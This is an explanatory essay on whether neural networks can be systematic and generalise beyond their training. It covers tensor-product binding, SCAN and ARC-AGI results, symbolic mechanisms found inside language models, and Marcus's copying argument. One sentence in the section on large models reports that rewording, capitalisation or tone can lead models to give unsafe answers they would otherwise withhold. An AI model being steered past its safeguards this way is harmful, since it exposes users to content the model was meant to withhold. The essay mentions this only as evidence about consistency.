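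Soon after the 1988 paper, Paul Smolensky showed that networks can also represent structure. Suppose a network represents each word as a list of numbers, with John as (2, 1) and Mary as (1, 3). Adding the lists for John and Mary gives (3, 4) for both "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John", so the sum does not record who saw whom.

Smolensky's solution was to give each role a list too, and to bind a word to its role by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. The result is called a tensor product. In this example, the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). The verb is omitted because it is the same in both sentences.

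| | Subject binding | Object binding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John saw Mary | John: 2, 2, 1, 1 | Mary: 1, −1, 3, −3 | 3, 1, 4, −2 |
| Mary saw John | Mary: 1, 1, 3, 3 | John: 2, −2, 1, −1 | 3, −1, 4, 2 |

The two sentences now have different representations, and the network can recover the words. To find the subject of the first sentence, it multiplies each pair of numbers by the subject role and adds the results, which gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 and 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2. Halving these gives (2, 1), which is John. The same steps with the object role give 2 and 6, and halving these gives (1, 3), which is Mary. The recovery is exact because the two role lists are at right angles, so neither word interferes with the other.

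A network built like this is systematic because any word it can represent can fill either role. No single unit stands for John, since each of the four numbers in the sum depends on both words. The method scales poorly to nested sentences because each level of nesting multiplies the length of the list. With 100 numbers per word and 10 per role, three levels take 100,000 numbers.

Smolensky agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that it takes considerable ingenuity to make networks do what symbolic systems do almost automatically. His design counters the claim that networks cannot represent structure, but it does not resolve the dilemma, because a designer chose the multiplication and a critic can call the result an implementation of symbols. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), several other connectionists had offered systematic networks by then, but no major defender of the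 symbolic view had conceded in print.

### Behaving systematically and having to

Goodale and Mascarenhas use a tiny language to distinguish systematic behaviour from an explanation of it. The language has two names, *a* and *b*, and one relation, R, so it has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store these as a list of four unrelated items, and its behaviour would be perfectly systematic. But if every speaker of the language has all four sentences, analysing them into names and a relation explains why nobody has only three, whereas the list does not.

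A list may be the most efficient way to store four sentences, but it soon becomes impractical as the vocabulary grows. A language with 1,000 names and 100 verbs has 100 million sentences of this form. A learner with limited memory would do much better to learn the 1,100 words and how they combine. Another possible explanation is that minds are systematic because they learn from varied experience and cannot store every case separately. Systematicity would then depend on the data as well as the design of the mind, and researchers can test whether this is true of networks.

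Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that tests of behaviour alone can mislead in both directions. A network may pass by using a shortcut that the test's designers overlooked. It may also have structured representations but fail because another part of the network does not use them. They therefore recommend looking inside the network as well.

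### Early failures

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. The command "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means to turn left twice, jump once and walk three times. In one test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, but included other verbs in phrases such as "look twice". The network then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". According to *Memorize or generalize?* (2018), the recurrent networks of the time failed the SCAN tests that required systematic composition.

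A convolutional network did better. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that the network got all the commands right when the test set was a random sample, but only 69.2% in the "jump" test and 56.7% when the new combination was "around right". Guessing would have scored almost zero, so the network had learned something about how the words combine, but it had not learned the rule, or it would have made no mistakes.

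The perfect score on random samples is weak evidence that a network can combine known parts systematically. Vegner and colleagues point out that even when training used only 2% of the commands, it included each of the simpler test commands (those without "and") eight times on average.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes one explanation of these failures. Standard training assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and new combinations break that assumption. Some researchers concluded that networks would always need added symbolic components.

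Later tests gave more mixed results. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report that standard transformers were almost perfect at using known words in familiar structures but failed almost completely on new structures, such as deeper nesting. Part of the problem was the test itself, because the same kind of network improved significantly when researchers removed irrelevant details from the form of the answers without changing their meaning. Earlier training on ordinary text also helped. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that T5, a language model pretrained this way, did substantially better than standard networks on such tests but still made mistakes.

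### Learning to learn new languages

In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported much better results from a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 tasks, each with its own miniature language. In one such language, "dax" might mean a red disc, "fep" a blue one and "kiki" a green one, while "dax blicket" means three red discs and "fep blicket" three blue ones. The network has to work out from these examples that "kiki blicket" means three green discs. Word meanings change from one language to the next, so the network can't store them in its weights and has to infer them from the examples each time.

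The network matched people's accuracy on new languages and made some of the same kinds of mistakes. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. Their result shows that a standard transformer can acquire much of the behaviour. But the training turned each new language into another example of a familiar kind of task, so the network may never have had to go beyond its training distribution.

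Woydt and colleagues found that the test languages were less new than they seemed. If we ignore which word had which meaning, 179 of the 200 test languages used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. The network's three lowest results across all 200 were 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst case, it confused a word for "twice" with one for "thrice", although the examples were enough to distinguish them.

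Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the grammar from the original study, generated 100 random strings, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

One of its failures was on strings of the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where the examples had shown the word for blue only on its own. "Red surround blue" means red, blue, red, and "blue thrice" means three blues. "After" puts the second part first, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network gave this answer in 46% of cases, or 64% when Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the order of the examples. Accuracy also depended on which colour was new. With the examples in their original order, it was 62% for green and 16% for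 yellow.

The original study had included a string of the same form, "blue surround blue after blue thrice", and the network had passed. But the correct answer is six blue discs, which a network could produce without getting the order right, so this easier string did not reveal the weakness.

The network also failed to learn rules that repeated a word nine times or only once. Function words in its training had always produced between two and eight discs. Repeating a word once only requires giving the word's ordinary meaning. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without rules of length four, it could not reliably learn those either, although it had seen shorter and longer ones.

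These results refute the claim that the 2023 network is fully systematic. They are much weaker evidence about scale, because they come from small transformers trained on a single kind of task. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current networks of generic design do not behave systematically, but this goes well beyond what they tested. For larger models, they cite GPT-4's score of 58% on the same task, from Lake and Baroni's study, but GPT-4 is now an old model. As with the small transformers, a large model's perfect score on a few kinds of string can hide many failures on others.

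### When more data and larger networks help

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) tested the effect of scale directly in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built families of tasks in which each task combines a few modules from a larger set. A module is a set of weights, and adding several modules together gives the weights of a small network. They trained an ordinary multilayer network, with no special mechanism for combining parts, to predict the small network's output from its input and a description of the modules used.

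With enough training tasks, larger networks did better on combinations that were not in the training data. When there were 16 modules and each task used up to three, the best networks' outputs accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the right answers, whether the task was described by a simple list, a sentence or a few worked examples. The number of training tasks needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

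Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a multilayer network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. There are 8,008 ways to choose six modules from 16 and 906,192 ways to choose six from 32, so doubling the modules multiplies the combinations by 113 but at most roughly doubles the units in their construction. This supports the idea that, as a language grows, learning the parts comes to take fewer resources than memorising the cases. However, like the universal approximation theorem, this result does not show that training will find such a network.

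The training tasks also have to cover the modules well. A network can't learn a module that never appears, and it may fail if two groups of modules never occur together. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), reaches a similar conclusion for images. Accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations of visual concepts, and more data of the same kind was not enough to fix this. Uselis and colleagues also varied concepts and combinations separately, and found that adding new ones helped. Scale therefore helps when it adds variety, and larger collections of text and images are usually more varied.

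### Symbol-like mechanisms inside networks

If large networks become systematic by learning the parts, researchers should be able to find traces of those parts inside them. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave the model two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third. After "cat pen cat" and "sun leg sun", for example, "map cup" should continue with "map". This pattern is called ABA. In the alternative, ABB, the third word repeats the second. The words were arbitrary, so the model could not rely on which words usually go together. It was right 95% of the time.

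Yang and colleagues traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that each collect information from other positions in the text:

- Symbol abstraction heads find which earlier word in an example matches its last word. They pass on the matching word's role, A or B, instead of the word itself.
- Symbolic induction heads use the roles in the two examples to predict the role that should come next.
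- Retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the third example and make it the answer.

To test whether the model used the roles, they copied internal activity from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt. They chose the prompts so that the examples ended in the same words and differed only in the roles those words played. The transfer pushed the model towards the answer that the ABB rule would give. Switching off the heads also showed that the model needed them for the task.

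Language models also have a way of binding words that resembles Smolensky's. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that, on some tasks, a model adds the same internal label to a person and to that person's attribute. Given "Alice friendly, Bob tall", it can identify Bob's attribute as the word that shares his label. Adding a label is enough because a transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each position in the text, whereas Smolensky's network had to fit the whole sentence into a single list.

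These mechanisms do not depend on the transformer's design, at least for simple patterns. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on a task with one example and a question. They then swapped the network's internal representations of roles A and B and measured how often its answer changed to fit the other rule. A high rate indicates that the network uses abstract roles.

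| Training condition | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 2 rules, 50 words | 0% |
| 2 rules, 100 words | 5% |
| 10 rules, 100 words | 95% |
| 2 rules, 500 words or more | close to 100% |
| Any word can play either role | 98% |
| Each word always plays the same role | close to 0% |

In the last case, networks could solve the training task by memorizing which words were As and which were Bs. They did well on ordinary test questions, but those trained on 100 words failed when the test reversed the roles. Li and Webb measured the rates when a network first reached 95% accuracy. After much longer training, even networks with small vocabularies switched to using abstract roles.

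A plain multilayer network without attention also developed abstract roles in all five runs, although it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer. Networks of this general kind existed in 1988, but this one had 17 million parameters and learned from five million examples, which nobody could have managed then. On this task, at least, the obstacle was the size of the network and its training set rather than the type of network.

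The findings have limits. Li and Webb's transformers developed heads that identify roles but applied the rule differently from Llama3-70B, and nobody yet knows how the plain network does it. ABA and ABB, which Gary Marcus and colleagues used in 1999 to argue that people process symbols, are very simple rules, and a network that masters them may still lack the structure needed for sentences or arguments. Finding structured information in a network doesn't prove that the network will use it. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer whose activity contained a task's hidden variables, but it did not use them for new combinations and failed.

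### Do large models still fail?

Some of the evidence against large models comes from *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, a smaller version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, and found problems with most of its responses. The model accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which has no coherent meaning. When asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it wrote a strange but grammatical one. It identified all 11 ungrammatical sentences in a list, but also rejected three of the five that Murphy and colleagues considered grammatical. They concluded that more computation alone would not produce human-like composition.

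Few of these prompts test systematicity as Fodor and Pylyshyn defined it. Many require the model to explain grammar or break it on purpose, which people can find difficult even in their own language. The Beijing sentence is a well-known illusion that many people accept at first. Sentences the model wrongly rejected include "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and they had no human results for comparison.

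Murphy and colleagues came closest to testing systematicity when they replaced a familiar word with an invented one. They first asked the model about "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", a grammatical sentence meaning that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. The model then wrongly accepted a version that had "glart" in place of "dog" and one word too many. The invented word may not have caused the mistake, because they did not test the extra word with "dogs".

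They did not test later models, so their results cannot show that the failures persist. Other evidence from 2026 suggests that large models have become much better at combining familiar parts in new ways. Eponon and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the architecture and that scale will not solve it. They cite the difficulty of ARC puzzles, which require working out new rules from a few examples, but GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 counts against this example. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture is further evidence of progress, since Lean rejects a proof if a variable stands for different things in different places.

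Such successes show what models can do, but not how consistently they do it, because a model can make many attempts at a proof and discard those that fail the check. Griffiths and colleagues also note that changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone could lead models to give unsafe answers that they would otherwise withhold. Such details would not affect a fully systematic system. It is also hard to show that a combination is new to a model trained on much of the Internet, so Vegner and colleagues suggest limiting the strongest claims to models whose training data researchers control.

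### Where the two sides stand

Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbols and networks explain the mind at different levels, a distinction they take from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the steps and representations the system uses. For example, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers and muscles explain how they do it. In their view, logic and grammar describe the problems that minds solve, and networks increasingly describe how minds approximate the solutions. They think that systematic behaviour by networks has undermined the old evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level. But they stress that networks show this behaviour only after training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code.

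Woydt and colleagues think neural networks still do not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's criteria, and they favour systems that combine networks with symbolic components. They do not rule out that networks could develop symbolic representations through training, and they regard reasoning models, which can check and correct their own work, as an important step. Millière and Buckner conclude that transformers can learn systematic computations over structured representations. They say researchers still debate whether this amounts to implementing a symbolic system.

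The philosopher Matthieu Queloz thinks the old dispute has obscured the harder demand that a system's thoughts form a consistent and coherent whole. In *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025), he distinguishes four senses of "the systematicity of thought" and argues that connectionism is compatible with the sense Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. But a model that understands both "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John" might still assert in one conversation what it denies in another.

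The evidence on the original dilemma partly supports both sides. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network's architecture does not guarantee systematicity, since whether Li and Webb's networks became systematic depended on their data. Fodor and Pylyshyn were also right that systematic networks might turn out to contain something like symbols. But these mechanisms arose through ordinary training, and calling them an "implementation" does not explain how. If the networks' internal states show how a learner can acquire symbols, they are relevant to psychology.

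Different critics would be persuaded by different evidence. Goodale and Mascarenhas want to know why no minds understand only half of such a pair, so better test scores would not persuade them. A proof that training on sufficiently varied data must lead ordinary networks to systematic solutions would come close to what they want. Woydt and colleagues would accept either a close examination of a model's representations or broad tests on unfamiliar tasks in which any mistakes followed a consistent pattern rather than appearing at random. Vegner and colleagues would be most struck by a network that behaved systematically without any structured representations, because it would escape both sides of the dilemma.

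Griffiths and colleagues would take symbols more seriously as an account of mental processes if networks were found to produce their behaviour by implementing symbolic systems, or if new kinds of evidence about people supported symbols. They suggest comparing people and networks on reaction times and patterns of error as well as accuracy. They also want to see networks trained on as much language as a child hears, which they put at 10 to 100 million words, compared with trillions for large models. Networks trained on this little data do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. If one acquired them, that would greatly strengthen the case that children can become systematic by learning alone.

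## Can networks follow a rule beyond the range of their training examples?

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked whether networks can rearrange familiar parts, while the psychologist Gary Marcus asked whether they can apply a rule to something they have never handled. A person who learns to copy what is on a page can also copy a symbol they have never seen. Marcus argued that the networks of the 1990s could not fully learn even this simple copying rule.

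### The network that could not copy odd numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers. It had one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with ten hidden units in between. When trained on all 1,024 possible numbers, it learned to copy them. When trained only on even numbers, which end in 0, it also ended its copies of odd numbers in 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, or the number of hidden units or layers did not help.

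*Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003), a chapter of a book first published in 2001, gives a shorter version. The training examples are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, and the right output is always the same as the input. When the input is 1111, people answer 1111, but the network usually outputs 1110. Both answers fit the examples, and Marcus called the network's answer mathematically sound, since the last digit was never 1 in training. He objected that people generalise differently, so such a network is a poor model of how they think.

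The network could represent the copying rule, because a strong connection from each input to its own output would be enough. The difficulty is in the way backpropagation changes the weights. For a connection from a hidden unit to an output unit with an S-shaped response, the formula is:

change in weight = learning rate × (target − output) × output × (1 − output) × activity of the hidden unit

Suppose the example is 1110, the hidden unit's activity is 0.8, the learning rate is 1, and every output is currently 0.5. The first output unit should give 1, so its weight rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. The last should give 0, so its weight falls by 0.1. Training on even numbers therefore has these effects:

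- The last output unit's target is always 0, so every example pushes its output down.
- The formula for its weights contains no other output unit's target. The practice that the other units get at producing 1s does not carry over.
- The last input is always 0, so the weights leaving it never change and keep their random starting values.
- When an odd number turns on the last input for the first time, untrained weights carry its signal to an output unit that has only ever learned to stay off.

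The output units share the hidden layer, so training one can change the features available to the others. But each output unit still has to learn separately how to use those features.

Marcus defined the training space as all inputs whose individual feature values each occurred somewhere in training. If a network is trained only on even numbers written in binary, odd numbers are outside this space, because no training example ended in 1. More examples from inside the space do not help the network with inputs outside it. For example, a network that predicts the next word, with a separate unit for each word, could learn "a rose is a rose" and the same sentence for 998 other words, and still fail on the thousandth word.

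Familiarity with the missing unit does not help either, because generalization depends on the range of examples for the particular rule. Marcus trained the copying network on all ten digits and then taught it to reverse strings using only even numbers. It did not extend reversal to odd numbers, even though it had produced 1s in every position when copying.

Sometimes a network makes the right prediction for the wrong reason. After training on sentences in which John and Bill each love Mary and Susan, one network predicted both "Mary" and "Susan" as continuations of "John blickets", each with an activity of about 0.7. Marcus then trained it on "John blickets Susan", and "Mary" became less likely. A person would not take the new sentence as a reason to doubt that John can blicket Mary.

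### Designs that avoid the problem

The argument applies to networks that learn the weights for each output separately. A network can instead represent a whole number by the activity of a single unit. If training on 2, 4, 6 and 8 sets its one weight to 1, it will also copy 7. Marcus accepted that such networks generalise freely, but counted them as implementations of a rule. They cannot learn arbitrary pairings, such as names and telephone numbers.

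Sharing weights, as convolution does, can also let a network extend the rule. Suppose each output unit receives only its own digit, and all units use the same weight and threshold. The first nine digits include both 0s and 1s in the training examples, so training might set the weight to 10 and the threshold to 5. The S-shaped curve then turns a 1 into 0.993 and a 0 into 0.007. The unit for the last digit uses the same weight and threshold, so the network copies odd numbers though it was trained only on even ones.

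Transformers share weights across positions too, and attention lets them copy content from one position to another. Griffiths and colleagues compare this to how a computer looks up an address in its memory. Language models also divide rare words into pieces. "Blicket" becomes a few short strings that the model has processed as input and produced as output many times, so the word is no longer outside the training space.

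When a token is missing from the training text, models can fail in much the way Marcus described. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT-3 models could not repeat certain strings. One was a Reddit username that had its own token but probably almost never appeared in training. Asked to repeat it, a model answered "distribute".

### Seven-month-old infants

Marcus needed evidence that people do generalise in this way without being taught a rule explicitly. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues played infants two minutes of "sentences" that followed the pattern ABA, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". Other infants heard the pattern ABB. All the infants then heard sentences made of new syllables, from speakers with flashing lights beside them. They looked longer when a sentence broke the pattern they had heard, such as "wo fe fe" after ABA. Infants could also distinguish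 AAB from ABB, so they were not just listening for a doubled syllable.

Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman replied with a network that could tell the patterns apart with new syllables after it was trained to judge whether each syllable was the same as the one before. Marcus objected that the training feedback came from a rule outside the network. That is a fair objection to the claim that the network needed no rule, but the infants had also heard speech for seven months and could have learned from it what counts as the same sound. The experiment shows that the infants could generalise the pattern, but not whether the ability was innate.

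People do not always extend what they learn this freely. Marcus describes a study in which people pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly altered the visual feedback at one or two locations. The participants adjusted their aim most near those locations and progressively less farther away.

### Inputs longer than those in training

The clearest modern version of Marcus's problem arises when a network is given inputs longer than its training examples. Some transformers learn a separate list of numbers to mark each position, just as Marcus's network had separate weights for each digit. If the training examples have at most 50 positions, the list for position 51 keeps its random starting values.

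The remedies work by removing this separateness. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained transformers to copy strings of up to 50 characters. With a suitable way of marking positions, the transformers also copied far longer strings. In their account, a transformer can do this by finding where the last few characters it wrote occur in the original, then copying the next one. This works at any length as long as no such run of characters occurs twice in the original.

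Addition is harder because the network has to line up digits and carry. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave each digit a marker for its place within its number, so that digits with the same place value shared a marker. They trained networks on numbers of up to 20 digits and reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit addition. During training they numbered the markers from a random starting point, so that short numbers gave the network practice with the markers it would need for long ones. The result is consistent with Marcus's diagnosis, because the test sums were longer than any in training but used only markers the network had already seen.

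Such results can be fragile. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) got from 40-digit addition in training to 100 digits in testing, but success depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Griffiths and colleagues point out that people also fail on long inputs, such as sentences with several nested clauses, and that linguists usually blame limited memory rather than ignorance of the rule. A similar limit may explain some of the networks' failures, but not those that occur only because the random starting weights were different.

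### Reworded problems and larger puzzles

Two studies from Apple tested whether language models follow general methods or rely on familiar examples. In one, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, which lowered the accuracy of most models they tested. They also added irrelevant remarks to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Part of the drop could come from assuming, as a pupil might, that a school problem contains no useless information. The models tested are now two years old.

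In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs it takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The models did well on small puzzles, but above a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, and including the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped.

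Critics found several problems with the study's method. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three had no solution under the rules, yet the study counted every answer to them as a failure. Lawsen also argued that models ran out of room to write all the moves, and found that they could write a program that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs.

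The objection that models lacked room to write out the solution is right for the largest towers. At ten tokens per move, 15 discs take about 328,000 tokens, and the models could write only 64,000. But ten discs take only about 10,000 tokens, and models failed there too. Occasional slips could also explain the failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 88% of puzzles with seven discs, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. So a model's success rate could fall sharply even if it had learned the rule and only occasionally misapplied it.

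Slips do not explain every failure, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river crossing that takes 11. The river puzzle requires more search, and the Internet probably contains fewer worked examples of it. The study could not separate these two explanations because nobody outside the companies that built the models knew exactly what data they had been trained on.

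### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles rules it has not met before. In the first two versions, each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal.

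| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Early 2024 | Best system | about 34% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | Highest competition score | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Competition winner | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best language model | 0.51% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
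| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The early scores are evidence against scale alone. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best scores stayed around 34%. Scores rose faster once systems did more computation on each puzzle, some by training further on its examples before answering and others by writing out long chains of thought. An unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 reached 88% on the first test in December 2024, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% a year later.

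*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model each game and stores its notes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with one that also preserved its reasoning between moves. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5% respectively. OpenAI's earlier report, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), described the same effect in GPT-5.6. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. Some of the low scores in spring 2026 were therefore due to models losing their earlier reasoning rather than being unable to find rules.

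The scoring also accounts for efficiency by comparing the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This makes it hard to argue that models succeed only by trying everything.

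### Does wider training remove the boundary or move it?

Almost every token in a language model's tests has occurred many times in its training, so most tests are inside the training space as Marcus defined it. Success on them makes his proof matter less in practice, though it does not contradict it. The proof also concerns only changes to weights, whereas a language model can pick up a new rule from examples in its input without changing them. Training has given it general ways of finding and applying rules, and it can use these on new rules.

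Networks may then be limited to the kinds of rule that their training covered. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network, for instance, could not learn to repeat a word nine times because its training never went beyond eight. The ARC results offer some support. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on only ARC's own puzzles, using one graphics card for an hour and a half. It scored 44% on the first ARC test but 7% on the second. Vakde notes that every concept in the first test's evaluation puzzles also occurs in its training puzzles. The winner of the 2025 competition relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes that models' reasoning was still limited by what their knowledge covered.

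The speed of recent progress suggests that the boundary is not very narrow. The games used for scoring ARC-AGI-3 are hidden, so models cannot memorise them, yet the best standard score rose from 0.51% to 81.2% in about nine months. During that time, however, developers could practise on public games of the same general kind. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will be a better test because it will try models on a new format before anyone can prepare for it. Faisal reports that it is meant to require new ideas instead of applying known ones. If wider training has only moved the boundary, scores should again start near zero and rise as developers adapt. If models have acquired a general ability to find rules, scores should start much higher. A low score, however, could also mean that inventing ideas is a different skill from finding rules.

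### Programs, proof checkers and hybrid systems

A model can avoid the problem of length by writing a program. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is a few lines long whether there are five discs or 15, so the model doesn't have to write anything longer than it saw in training. The computer then applies the rule exactly, as many times as necessary. Similarly, a short proof can cover every whole number, and the proof checker Lean can check it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these two versions of one model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form in 30 hours.

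Many of the best ARC systems also write programs. In an entry from Tufa Labs, the eventual winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, a small language model played by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a language model write and test programs for each puzzle. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, the system keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code. It scored 87.22 on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard and 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 one, without training any weights on the test games. Frieder credits the results to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

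In the 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argued that such systems vindicate the critics, because companies improved their models by adding a code interpreter, which is a symbolic system of the kind critics had recommended all along. This is consistent with his 1998 position, which did not rule out networks combined with machinery for handling variables. The opposing view is that a network that has learned to use a tool is still a network. It chooses the tool, writes the program and interprets the result, and the tool is no more part of the network than a mathematician's computer is part of the mathematician's mind.

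If a hybrid system's success depends mainly on its symbolic part, adding that part to a fixed network should help greatly, and removing it should leave failures that larger networks do not overcome. If success depends mainly on the network, better networks should do much better with the same tools and gradually need them less.

Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without this method and 95.35% with it, using the same weights. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because they reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Their harness also kept a history of each game, which helps even without a program.

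With the standard harness, however, changing the network from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the score from 7.78% to 62.7%. Symbolic systems without a network have so far done much worse on these tests. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of the usual cost. Combining it with the winning 2025 network gave 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, better than either alone but far below the language-model-based systems of late 2026.

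GPT-6 Astra doesn't clearly support either side. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models and wrote the rules as logical statements in a shorthand it developed itself. The network produced the symbols, which counts against the idea that engineers have to build them in. But it also solved the games by stating explicit rules and working from them, much as the symbolic critics said a mind must. A fairer test of the network alone would give a model copying, addition and puzzle tasks well beyond the lengths in its training, without any tools. If the hybrid reading is right, accuracy should keep collapsing at some length however much the network improves. Otherwise, the failures should come to resemble a careful person's slips, becoming more common in longer tasks but remaining errors the model can find and correct by checking its work.

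## Can grammar be learned from examples alone?

Children learn grammar mainly by hearing sentences, and adults rarely tell them which sentences would be wrong. In 1967 the theorist E. Mark Gold proved that for some classes of languages, no learner can always succeed this way. Many linguists saw the theorem as support for Noam Chomsky's view that children are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Language models, which learn to write grammatically from examples alone, have reopened the question.

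### Gold's theorem

Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. In his model, a learner hears an endless series of correct sentences, in which every sentence of the language appears at least once, and guesses a grammar after each one. The learner identifies the language if its guesses eventually settle permanently on a correct grammar. It knows which class the language belongs to and must succeed on every language in that class, whatever order the sentences come in.

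Gold proved that no learner can do this if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Suppose the only word is "ha". Language 1 contains just "ha", language 2 contains "ha" and "ha ha", and so on, while the infinite language contains every string of "ha"s. A speaker can defeat any learner as follows:

- Say "ha" until the learner guesses language 1. It must do so eventually, because language 1 may be all there is.
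- Say "ha ha" until the learner guesses language 2.
- Continue with "ha ha ha", and so on without end.

The learner hears every sentence of the infinite language but keeps changing its guess. If it avoids this by settling on the infinite language at some point, it will be wrong whenever the language it is hearing is finite, and no correct sentence will ever reveal the mistake.

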